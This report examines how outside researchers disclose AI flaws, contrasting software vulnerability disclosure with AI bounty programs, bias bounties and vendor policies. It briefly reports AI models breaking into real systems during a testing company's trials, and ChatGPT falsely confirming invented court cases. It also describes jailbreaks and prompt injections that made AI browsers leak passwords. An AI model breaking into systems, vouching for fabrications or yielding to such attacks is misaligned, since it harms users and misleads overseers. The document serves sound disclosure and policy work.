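# Third-Party Flaw Disclosure for General-Purpose AI: Program Scope and Coordination

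## How software security handles outside reports, and what AI changes

Third-party flaw disclosure is the practice of outsiders reporting faults in a company's products to the company and, in time, to the public. Software security has about thirty years of established practice in handling these reports. General-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and the chatbots and agents that companies build on them, has much less. "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West," Shayne Longpre of MIT says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. The present debate took shape in March 2025, when more than 30 researchers, with Longpre as lead author, proposed a common scheme for AI. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, they started from the problem that even a well-meaning user struggles to notify a developer of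 a flaw, and struggles more to get it fixed.

In April 2026, a researcher working alone put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Programs usually depend on packages, ready-made components that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). The models occasionally recommended packages that do not exist, and all five models produced 104 of the same nonexistent names. Registering a package is free and takes only an email address, so an attacker who publishes malware under one of those names, where the registry's rules allow it, can reach users of all four companies at once.

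The finder of this fault has no obvious party to tell, because no single developer can remove it. Churilov suspects that the models share training data and overextend the same naming conventions, so retraining at one company would leave the other companies' models unchanged. The registries can block names, but they do not make the models. Churilov sent an early, longer version of the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages. PyPI found that its rules left 41 of the names open to registration, and Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names open. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. Churilov's November 2026 revision still lists sharing the results with the four developers as a plan. On April 30, a day after sending the private reports, Churilov committed the full list to a public code repository by mistake, and it stayed there for six months.

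Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *FLARE-AI* that AI researchers asked them more than once where to report flaws that affected several developers. Often the only answer was a handful of separate reporting systems, each with its own form and expectations.

### The procedure in software

The software industry usually handles outside reports of flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines it as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the affected parties share it, and then disclosing the vulnerability and its remedies, including to the public. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988.

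The process starts with discovery. For example, a finder notices that a web server crashes on an overlong request, and that a carefully built request would let a stranger run code on the machine. The finder writes down the steps that reproduce the crash and sends them privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors ship the same code, the report can go to a coordinator, who finds the right people at each company and helps them agree on a publication date. An analyst at the vendor triages the report by repeating the steps, confirming that the fault is real and ranking it against everything else in the queue. Engineers then write and test a fix, usually a patch. The vendor or the coordinator obtains an identifier so that everyone discussing the vulnerability knows they mean the same one. Publication comes next, in an advisory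 that describes the problem and the remedy.

This sequence broadly follows CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an expanded version of the international standard ISO/IEC 30111. CERT/CC adds a final phase, deployment, because a patch protects nobody until the people who run the server install it.

Under this arrangement, the finder agrees to delay publication, and in exchange the vendor accepts that the flaw will eventually become public. Ninety days is a common waiting period. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites an early AI example in which researchers who found that ChatGPT could leak its training data told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. If a vendor refuses to accept a report at all, the finder's only remaining option is to publish anyway and argue the case publicly.

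The identifier normally comes from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalog that MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run since 1999. MITRE authorizes other organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign entries within their own scope. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, handles reports about Apache projects. MITRE hears appeals. In the US National Vulnerability Database, each entry also lists the affected products in a standard naming scheme, the type of weakness, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness and how much damage would follow. A hospital's IT department can use this information to check whether it runs the affected product and how urgently it should patch. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted only two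 entries that MITRE recognized as machine-learning vulnerabilities, one of them for an email filter whose scores revealed enough for an outsider to build a copy of it.

### Programs, bounties and who does the testing

A disclosure program is a vendor's published channel for outside reports, with rules on which systems and faults are in scope, what finders may do while testing, and when they may publish. Many programs add safe harbor, a promise not to pursue finders who act in good faith. The open project behind disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* supplies template policies to organizations and keeps a directory where finders can look up the right contact. A bounty program pays for valid reports. Payment draws more reports, often for less than a company would spend finding the same bugs with its own staff, but it tends to bring conditions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic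 run bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse). Applicants must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Many kinds of AI fault have no disclosure program for people who want to report them without payment or a contract.

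It also matters who does the testing. In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff test the model. In contracted evaluation, the developer hires outsiders, who get better access and direct contact with the people in charge, but on the developer's terms. Third-party evaluation comes from people the developer neither employs nor pays to test, such as academics, hobbyists, journalists and ordinary users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have experience with the last two. Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. The two write that these developers listen, but dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, as an outsider, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a jailbreak with evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

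Access does not guarantee coordination either. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last.

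### Evidence that disclosure speeds up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known test of the bargain. It models how long vendors took to patch vulnerabilities recorded by CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and compares public vulnerabilities with those known only to the vendor. Disclosure raised the chance that a patch would appear at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

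The study is observational, and vulnerabilities do not become public at random. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), a blog post, reanalyzed the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that in the raw figures public vulnerabilities waited longer for a patch than private ones. Its author attributed this to finders tending to report the dangerous ones privately and vendors fixing those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, he estimated that the average wait was 35% longer under private disclosure, about 90% longer for minor vulnerabilities and 13% longer for severe ones. He called the averaging "hand waving", and the model explained only about 15% of the variation. A later version of the model explained 23% and gave 63% instead of 35%.

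The regression also estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient on the variable that the post labels "privately disclosed" should mean faster patches, the opposite of the post's reading. The label may be reversed, but the percentages are unreliable either way. The direction of the original result is plausible, since customers ask a vendor about a public problem, and the effect may well be largest for problems the vendor would otherwise have put off.

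The result has three limits when applied to AI. It comes from software of more than twenty years ago, and it concerns the pressure of publication rather than the benefit of having a reporting channel. It also measures days until a patch, and many AI faults have no patch.

### What is different about AI models

Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, a report that one unwanted message got through is almost useless to the vendor, who already knows the error rate and will at most add the message to the training data. A report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is very useful. A wide range of cases falls between these two, where a pattern counts as a fault only if it is frequent or bad enough, and showing that requires a fair sample, not just one screenshot. In Churilov's case, for example, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the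 packages that each model mentioned did not exist, so any single wrong name was a routine error. The finding was that five models repeated the same 104 nonexistent names. There are also outputs that a developer would not accept even once.

The patch for the web server in the earlier example removed a faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line to remove. The developer can retrain the model, change its architecture, filter its inputs or outputs, or narrow the purpose for which it is offered, but none of these cleanly separates a vulnerable version from a repaired one. When researchers at the University of Washington studied AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them for the user, they found attacks that currently have no clear fix that would keep the browsers useful. Perplexity and OpenAI declined their report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Google has said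 that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right about different faults, since a filter can learn to recognize one family of prompts without making the underlying model any safer.

A finder may not know which AI model they tested. Installed software has a version number that the user can read, but most people reach an AI model through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can swap or retrain the model without notice. When Churilov requested a model labelled V3.2 from DeepSeek's service, some of the responses carried the identifier of a different model, V4 Flash. A finder in that position may not be able to say which model had the flaw or, once the developer changes the model, show that the flaw ever existed.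 Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report they need the model, its version, the route by which the user reached it and the user's location, while most reporting forms ask for little more than the model's name. One advantage of hosting is that a change to the model reaches every user at once, so the slow deployment phase almost disappears. That phase remains in full for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

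Software security is also built around attackers. Under the CVE program's definition, a vulnerability must be a weakness that someone can exploit to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. But a model can cause harm without being attacked. Cattell and colleagues describe a model that an independent auditor certifies as free of demographic bias, but that later proves biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people in that group need to know, and the developer needs a chance to fix the model, but the flaw doesn't qualify for the CVE list because it involves no exploit or intruder.

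Software flaws already cross company lines, because many products share libraries and a flaw in a library affects every product that uses it. But a library has a maintainer who can issue one fix for all of them. AI models can share a flaw because they learned from similar text or because the same trick works on all of them. These flaws have no common maintainer, so each developer decides alone how to respond. In 2025, the security firm LayerX found that a web page could trick AI browsers into revealing a user's passwords, and it reported the problem to six vendors. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic issued a fix that LayerX says did not hold, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three never replied.

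A coordinator can notify vendors of a flaw but cannot make them act. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots with nearly identical wording. CERT/CC notified seven companies between March 6 and April 8, 2025, and published the note on April 25. CERT/CC reported that various vendors had changed their services, but the note includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, which called the issue a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability.

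AI is unsettling the older procedure too, because models now find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. A private waiting period makes sense only if others are unlikely to find the same vulnerability in the meantime. Jacob Bachmeyer argued on the oss-security mailing list in April 2026 that a second person who asks a model a similar question should expect a similar result, and that everyone should therefore treat a vulnerability found this way as already public (quoted in Gutmann, 2026, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

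### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

Because AI faults are so varied, people who write about disclosure need more words than "bug". The definitions in *FLARE-AI* are a convenient base.

A **flaw**, the broadest category, is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. (Cattell and colleagues instead define it by what the developer intended the model to do.) For example, an image generator has a flaw if its maker promises balanced output but it draws nearly every surgeon as a man, even if no one has attacked it.

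A **vulnerability** is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. This definition comes from the CVE program. The AI browsers that gave passwords to a malicious page had a vulnerability in this sense. Longpre and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security professionals use it for software threats.

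A **hazard**, a term from safety engineering, is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, whether or not anyone means harm. One example is an unregistered package name that five models recommend.

An **incident** is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, AI models broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

One fault can fit several of these categories. The unregistered package name is a flaw in the models and a hazard to programmers, and it leads to an incident when someone installs malware published under that name. The category matters in practice because reporting forms sort by it. Longpre and colleagues compared the large developers' forms and found that Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's accepted vulnerabilities, while a second OpenAI form accepted safety incidents. The finder with the image generator would have had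 trouble filling in any of them, with no exploit to show and no harmed user to name.

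## The case for accepting every kind of flaw

Some researchers think developers should accept reports of any flaw, whether or not an attacker could use it or it has hurt anyone yet, and sort the reports after they arrive. Disclosure programs would then take the report about the image generator, which has no exploit and no victim. Three papers make most of the case: the 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues; *To Err is AI* by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), which describes a public trial of that proposal; and *FLARE-AI* by Longpre and colleagues. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face is an author of all three, and three other people worked on two of them, so the papers are closer to one school of thought than to three independent findings.

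### What outside finders add

Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own general-purpose systems, particularly once people use them in settings that nobody considered during development. Outside experts and users together know more subjects than an in-house team, try different methods, and do more testing because there are more of them. They are also more independent, since an employee who finds a serious flaw the week before a launch has reasons to play it down that an outsider does not. According to *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle et al., 2023), companies often audit their systems defensively, after public criticism, and rarely draw on what the affected communities know.

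The best-documented example, Twitter's photo cropping, predates ChatGPT. Twitter used to crop photo previews automatically, with a model that predicted which point in a picture would most attract the eye. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the crop favored Madland's white face over a Black colleague's. According to Tech Brew (2021), thousands of users saw the thread and many began running their own tests. One user objected that a single picture cannot show a systematic bias, so another ran 92 trials with pairs of lighter- and darker-skinned faces. In a much larger analysis, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, company researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) confirmed systematic disparities and recommended giving up this kind of cropping. They added that fairness statistics alone would miss some of the harm, such as a crop that centers on a woman's body instead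 of her head. In May 2021, Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped.

That summer the company paid outsiders to look for more. The idea of a bias bounty, a bug bounty for unfair algorithms, dates to at least 2018, when Amit Elazari published "We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms" in Vice. Other companies were also offering bounties for problems besides security flaws. In January 2022, researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that studies harm from algorithms, listed programs at Google and Facebook for reports of data abuse, and one at the video game company Rockstar Games for errors in the software that flags cheating players. But Twitter was the first company to offer a bounty for algorithmic bias, according to Communications of the ACM's *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties*.

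Twitter published the cropping model and its code, and the contest ran for a week. The winner altered faces to see what raised their scores, and found that the model favored slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. The runner-up showed that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and also studied how it treated people with disabilities in group photos. Other entrants found that it favored English over Arabic script in memes, and emojis with lighter skin. One found that it picked out the last panel of a comic strip, which gave away the joke. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that several entries covered groups the company's own analysis had left out, including veterans and religious groups.

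Kayser-Bril's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* quotes Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team as saying "It would have taken us a year" to find everything the contest found. Twitter received more than 30 entries and paid $7,000 in total, which Kayser-Bril estimates is about two weeks of a software engineer's wages. Clarke was speaking at an awards ceremony and not reporting a measurement, but the range of findings makes the figure believable. The contest is weaker evidence that reports lead to repairs, because Twitter was already abandoning the algorithm. The complaints of 2020 are better evidence that they do, and those reached the company through a public row because it had no channel for them.

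Several bias bounties followed. The first one from a group called Bias Buccaneers involved Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk and Oracle, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

### Harm without an attacker

McGregor and colleagues build their argument on two entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. *Incident 541* concerns Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawsuit over an injury on a flight. Steven Schwartz, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research, and in 2023 the court discovered that the resulting brief cited decisions that did not exist. In *Incident 623*, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, got invented citations from Google's chatbot Bard and passed them to an attorney, who filed them. The first court imposed a $5,000 fine, and the second declined to punish Cohen. Both incidents harmed the lawyers,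 their clients and the courts, although nobody had exploited a vulnerability.

The details of the Mata case suggest that a flaw report could have been useful to ChatGPT's developers, even though language models are known to make things up. McGregor and colleagues raise the objection that the invented cases may have been ordinary errors at the expected rate, so a report would have told the developers nothing. But when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were and that they were on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two standard legal databases, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Schwartz told the judge, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (Fortune, 2023). Confirming an invented case when a user tries to check it is a more specific problem than inventing one, and a finder could test for it across a few hundred questions and report how often it happens.

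The harm became common. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had counted 2,334 court cases with hallucinated material by November 2026. Most of them involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and such people are poorly placed to notice a fake. Charlotin does not think the total is large, all things considered. The quarterly count also fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, which he attributes mainly to better models.

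These numbers support the claim that serious harm can occur without an attacker. They are much weaker evidence that a reporting channel would have prevented it. Mata v. Avianca was international news and the developers knew that their models invented citations, yet some 2,000 cases followed. A channel is most useful for patterns the developer has not noticed, such as the flaws involving white hair and Arabic script that Twitter had missed.

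### Reports that nobody gets to judge

Twitter also ran a permanent bounty for security bugs. In the contest announcement, Twitter (2021) warned entrants not to send bias reports there, because staff would close them as "Not Applicable". After the contest ended on August 6, 2021, people who found new biases could no longer submit them to either program and were back to tweeting about them.

Advocates of broad scope object to this kind of rule because it dismisses a report based on its label, before anyone has looked at the evidence. The finder has to choose the label, often without knowing what caused the behavior or what others could do with it. For example, the nonexistent package names in Churilov's study look like a routine accuracy problem, but someone could exploit them by registering one. Longpre and colleagues would therefore accept every kind of flaw and start with three yes-or-no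 questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine where the report goes. A yes to the third stops the normal submission and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that wider intake requires more structured questions, but expect it to miss fewer real flaws.

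The argument for broad intake is that refusing a good report does more harm than accepting a worthless one. A worthless report wastes some of an analyst's time, but when a program refuses a good one, the flaw stays in place and the finder may give up or publish it. Longpre and colleagues blame confusing channels in part for the many jailbreaks that people post on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. The argument holds only as long as worthless reports don't bury the good ones, and a security team with a full queue may reasonably fear that they will.

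### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

A program that accepts every kind of flaw still needs a way to tell flaws from ordinary mistakes. Cattell and colleagues propose one called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which grew out of discussions at a public AI testing event. Writing for AI Village, the hacker community that hosted the event's successor, Cattell calls it the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. It has four main parts.

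The scheme is based on an extended **model card**. A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model is for, how it performs and where its limits lie. The extended card must cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and state its intent and scope. Intent is the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible. For example, an image generator's developer might commit to showing people in various careers at the demographic rates of the United States. Scope lists the system's limits, above all the known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. The developer of a model released without protections might declare that "prompt injections are out of scope". In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. A valid report shows behavior that contradicts the card. The same output can therefore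 be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another, whereas the CVE program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

Cards go out of date as people find new uses for a model, so the second part is a **common-use clause**. The developer sets a threshold, for example a percentage of users, and reviews actual use every three or six months. Any use above the threshold goes onto the card, and finders can report flaws in that use even if the developer never planned for it. Cattell and colleagues would eventually like an independent body or a coalition of developers to keep a shared, numbered list of common uses.

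An independent panel settles disputes. The developer is often the only party able to verify a flaw in a hosted model, and Cattell and colleagues do not think it should also make the final decision. The panel can examine confidential data that the developer would not show to the finder. It can also reject a report that relies on a skewed sample, which protects the developer from a finder with a political point to make. Cattell and colleagues expect few disputes to reach the panel.

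Finders submit the inputs they used and the outputs that the model should not have produced, and software reruns the inputs to verify the flaw. The system keeps the samples from accepted reports and uses them to test later versions of the model, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

In August 2024, organizers tried out the framework on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference. One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "policy researcher", noticed that OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and some of it was wrong or invented.

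Under the framework, the researcher submits the legal questions and OLMo's answers, says whether the problem is isolated or systematic, and identifies the passage in the card that the answers contradict. The institute first checks that the samples show what the report claims, then decides whether the behavior falls within the card's scope and violates its stated intent. In this case it did, because the institute had written that OLMo supported all common uses of language models. The institute agreed and changed the card to rule out legal advice.

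If the institute had replied that the researcher had picked out a few bad answers, the researcher could have appealed, and the panel could have asked the institute for results from a fair sample of legal questions. If the card had not covered legal advice at all, the panel would have considered whether this was a common use of OLMo and how severe and widespread the harm was. After consulting the institute, the panel could have recommended adding legal advice to the card or taking interim precautions. It could also have decided that the public should know about the problem even though it was out of scope.

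The institute added a sentence to OLMo's model card, but the model went on answering legal questions as before. McGregor and colleagues write that the new card substantially reduces the likelihood of another Mata case among responsible users, which seems optimistic. A company building a legal product on OLMo may well read the card, but Schwartz checked the citations by asking the chatbot, and a lawyer who does that is unlikely to look up its documentation. They also advise a developer that lacks the expertise to judge reports about a use to consider prohibiting that use and tuning the model to refuse it, which would do more to prevent another such case.

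### Two definitions of a flaw

Cattell and colleagues (2024) judge a flaw against the model's documented intent and scope, whereas Longpre and colleagues (2026) judge it against explicit or implicit policies on matters such as safety and security. The two definitions agree on most reports but can differ on OLMo. Suppose the institute changes the model card to say that OLMo is not for legal advice, and the next day a user asks for a precedent and OLMo invents one. This is no longer a flaw under the 2024 definition, and only the common-use clause could make it reportable again. It is still a flaw under the 2026 definition, provided that the institute has at least an unwritten expectation that its model will not make up court decisions.

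The 2024 definition is wider in one respect, because it covers behavior that contradicts a model's documentation. If a developer's model card specifies summaries of under 100 words and the model regularly writes 150, the behavior fits that definition, but it would be hard to call it a matter of safety, security or undesirable effects.

Written documentation gives both sides a common reference when they disagree. McGregor and colleagues write that nobody can show that a system violates its design intent unless the developer has stated that intent. The drawback is that the developer writes the document. Cattell and colleagues observe that Meta's model card for Llama 2 was extensive, while the French company Mistral published a card for a base model, meant for others to adapt, that was too sparse for their process to work. Careful companies therefore expose themselves to more valid reports than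 companies that promise little.

Implicit policies close that loophole, but someone then has to say what they are. Longpre and colleagues concede that any definition of a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable AI behavior, and that others may dispute their choices. The judges at DEF CON faced this problem with content such as depictions of religious figures, which can be illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Programs could use the broader definition to decide whether to accept a report, because mistakes at that stage are easy to correct, and the documentary definition to rule on the report afterwards, because it gives firmer grounds for a decision.

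### Four meanings of "in scope"

A developer can accept every kind of flaw report without paying for every report or fixing every flaw. The phrase "in scope" makes this easy to misunderstand because it can refer to four separate commitments. A report is *accepted* if the program takes it in and someone reads it. It is *answered* if the finder receives a decision with reasons. It is *rewarded* if the developer pays for it, and *remedied* if the developer changes something as a result.

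A developer can make some of these commitments without the others. Twitter's contest accepted more than 30 entries and rewarded five. The Allen Institute remedied the flaw in the legal-advice report by editing a document. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report, so the report was at best accepted. Cattell and colleagues let a developer list a problem on the card instead of remedying it, and then reject later reports of the same problem. Their scheme therefore accepts a narrower range of reports than the one Longpre and colleagues propose.

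Accepting every kind of flaw requires only the first two commitments. A developer could read and answer reports about bias or invented case law, keep its bounty money for security bugs, and fix flaws in order of severity. It would still have to be frank about its limits. Tech Monitor reports that an organization offering a bias bounty needs a procedure for duplicates and for claims it disputes, and that it should say what it can change and by when.

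Reading and answering reports also costs money. The Algorithmic Justice League's researchers write that organizations need "digestive systems" to prioritize, assess and act on reports of algorithmic harm, and a company that accepts reports without one gains little. A report about legal advice may need a lawyer to judge it, and a report about drug doses may need a pharmacist.

Dropping the other two commitments also has drawbacks. Kayser-Bril points out that about 25 of Twitter's entrants won nothing, and doubts that bias bounties will rival security bounties until people can make a living from them. Companies pay for security bugs because customers care about security and regulators require them to disclose data breaches. The people a biased algorithm harms are often not its paying customers, so a developer that accepts their reports and then does nothing loses little business. Kayser-Bril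 concludes that regulators will have to pressure developers.

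## The case for limiting programs to security vulnerabilities

Many AI companies accept reports of security vulnerabilities but not reports about a model's answers. In 2024, OpenAI's rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd offered no payment for reports of issues such as jailbreaks, hallucinations, and getting the model to write malicious code. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked finders to report them through a separate, unpaid form.

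*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which takes its title from Google's rules, collects the reasons companies give for such exclusions. Eight companies ruled out AI reports that show too little impact. Asana, a project-management software company, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven companies regarded the behavior as expected, and the travel site Skyscanner called some of it "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five, including Meta, objected that finders could not reproduce the problem consistently. Four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, cited the lack of a direct fix. Google also excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

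These reasons make sense if a bounty is a purchase. Suppose a company receives two reports on the same day. One shows that a specially built link opens another customer's chat history. The other shows that the chatbot will write an insulting poem if the user asks it to play a pirate. An engineer can confirm the first report in minutes and close the hole. The only victim in the second is the person who asked for the poem. If the company pays for that report and blocks the pirate prompt, the finder can get the same result by asking the chatbot to play a sailor. A security bounty works because each payment removes a fault, but nobody knows how many ways a jailbreak can be reworded.

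A narrow program is also easier for finders to use. They can work out in advance whether a flaw that lets an attacker steal a user's chat history will earn a reward, but they would have to guess how a company values a report that its model wrote an insulting poem.

### Judging a report by what the attacker achieved

A second argument for a narrow program is that AI vulnerabilities need no special treatment. On this view, it matters whether someone has broken a security property, such as the confidentiality of customers' data, but not which technique they used. Piao and colleagues present this as one of two ways to read their findings.

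An online shop might have a search box and a support chatbot, both connected to its order database. One attacker types database commands into the search box, a decades-old attack called SQL injection, and gets a customer's home address. Another gets the same address by typing a persuasive paragraph into the chatbot. The customer suffers the same harm in both cases, and the shop has the same reason to pay for a report of either flaw. Its existing policy covers the chatbot if the chatbot is on the list of systems in scope.

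Some evidence suggests that companies work this way. The policy of Cursor, an AI coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities when Piao and colleagues read it, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. A rule about outcomes also lasts longer than a list of attacks because the company doesn't have to amend it whenever researchers name a new technique.

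Supporters of this view can attribute the remaining AI faults to higher expectations. As Piao and colleagues point out, nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, yet people do expect a chatbot's developer to stop it from writing one. That expectation may be reasonable, but it has little to do with computer security.

The argument is convincing as advice to a security team. It shows that a separate list of AI attacks is often unnecessary, and that a company should not reject a report of a data leak merely because the attacker used a prompt. The outcome test excludes the invented court cases and the biased image generator from the security program because neither breaks a security property, but it doesn't determine whether another team should read those reports.

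### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues conducted the largest study of these policies. They sampled 264 distinct vendors from nine categories of AI products listed by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through search engines, and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found 168 policies and tracked them up to August 2025.

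The researchers used each policy's headings to split it into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and response times. They then searched for AI terms and extracted 422 passages from the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them coded the rest. They also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes since 2018.

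Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports of any kind. Another 40% ran a bounty program, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities, although about half of the companies that make their own models did. The table gives Piao and colleagues' counts of how often the policies put some common kinds of AI report in or out of scope.

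| Kind of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Broken authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The order matches the outcome test's prediction. Companies nearly always accept reports that describe a broken security property and are least likely to accept reports about the content of an answer. But each row is based on very few policies. The sample of 264 vendors yielded only 11 mentions of jailbreaks and seven of hallucinations, so if one more company had accepted hallucinations, the acceptance rate would have doubled. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with that rate appearing as both 17% and 14% and the rate for harmful output as both 45% and 42%. The counts also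 leave out exceptions. The travel company Priceline, for example, reviews AI reports case by case and pays for problems that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way".

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles and call 46 vendors (17%) *proactive*. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attacks to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI problems to an unpaid form or address outside the main program.

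The 115 *silent* vendors (44%) have a channel for reporting security problems but have written nothing about AI. Of these, 49 use a bounty platform whose submission form offers AI categories, so a finder can file an AI report without knowing whether the company wants it.

The paper classes the remaining 103 vendors (39%) as *restrictive*, but the label is misleading because 96 of them have no reporting channel at all and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. (The 46 proactive vendors and these seven make 53, but the paper counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI.) Refusing every AI report is therefore rare. Far more companies have not addressed the question, and those that have usually accept some kinds of report and exclude others.

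Companies that pay for AI vulnerabilities mostly price them like other bugs. Of 33 bounty programs with public rates, 20 used the same rates for AI vulnerabilities and other bugs, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most other bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for its most serious security bugs.

### How the policies compare with incidents and research

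The same researchers checked whether companies ask for reports of the problems that actually occur. They examined 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, involving 47 of the vendors they had studied. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors listed such problems as in scope. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), but these accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

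The policies look more like the research literature. More than half of the AI work published at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 dealt with technical attacks such as adversarial examples, model extraction and poisoned training data. Companies were slower than researchers to take up these attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor invited reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection, which Asana was already willing to consider in 2020.

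The mismatch with recorded incidents is weaker evidence against narrow programs than it looks. The database relies on news stories and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's false statement about a politician than a data leak that a company quietly patched. Security conferences also favor technical attacks. A company may sensibly pay for reports of ways to steal its model before anyone has used them.

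Still, harmful content makes up a large part of the public record, and few companies have said where to report it. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies at least track such problems through a dedicated safety channel, and that the 36% with no channel publish an email address. They do not go as far as recommending that security programs accept these reports.

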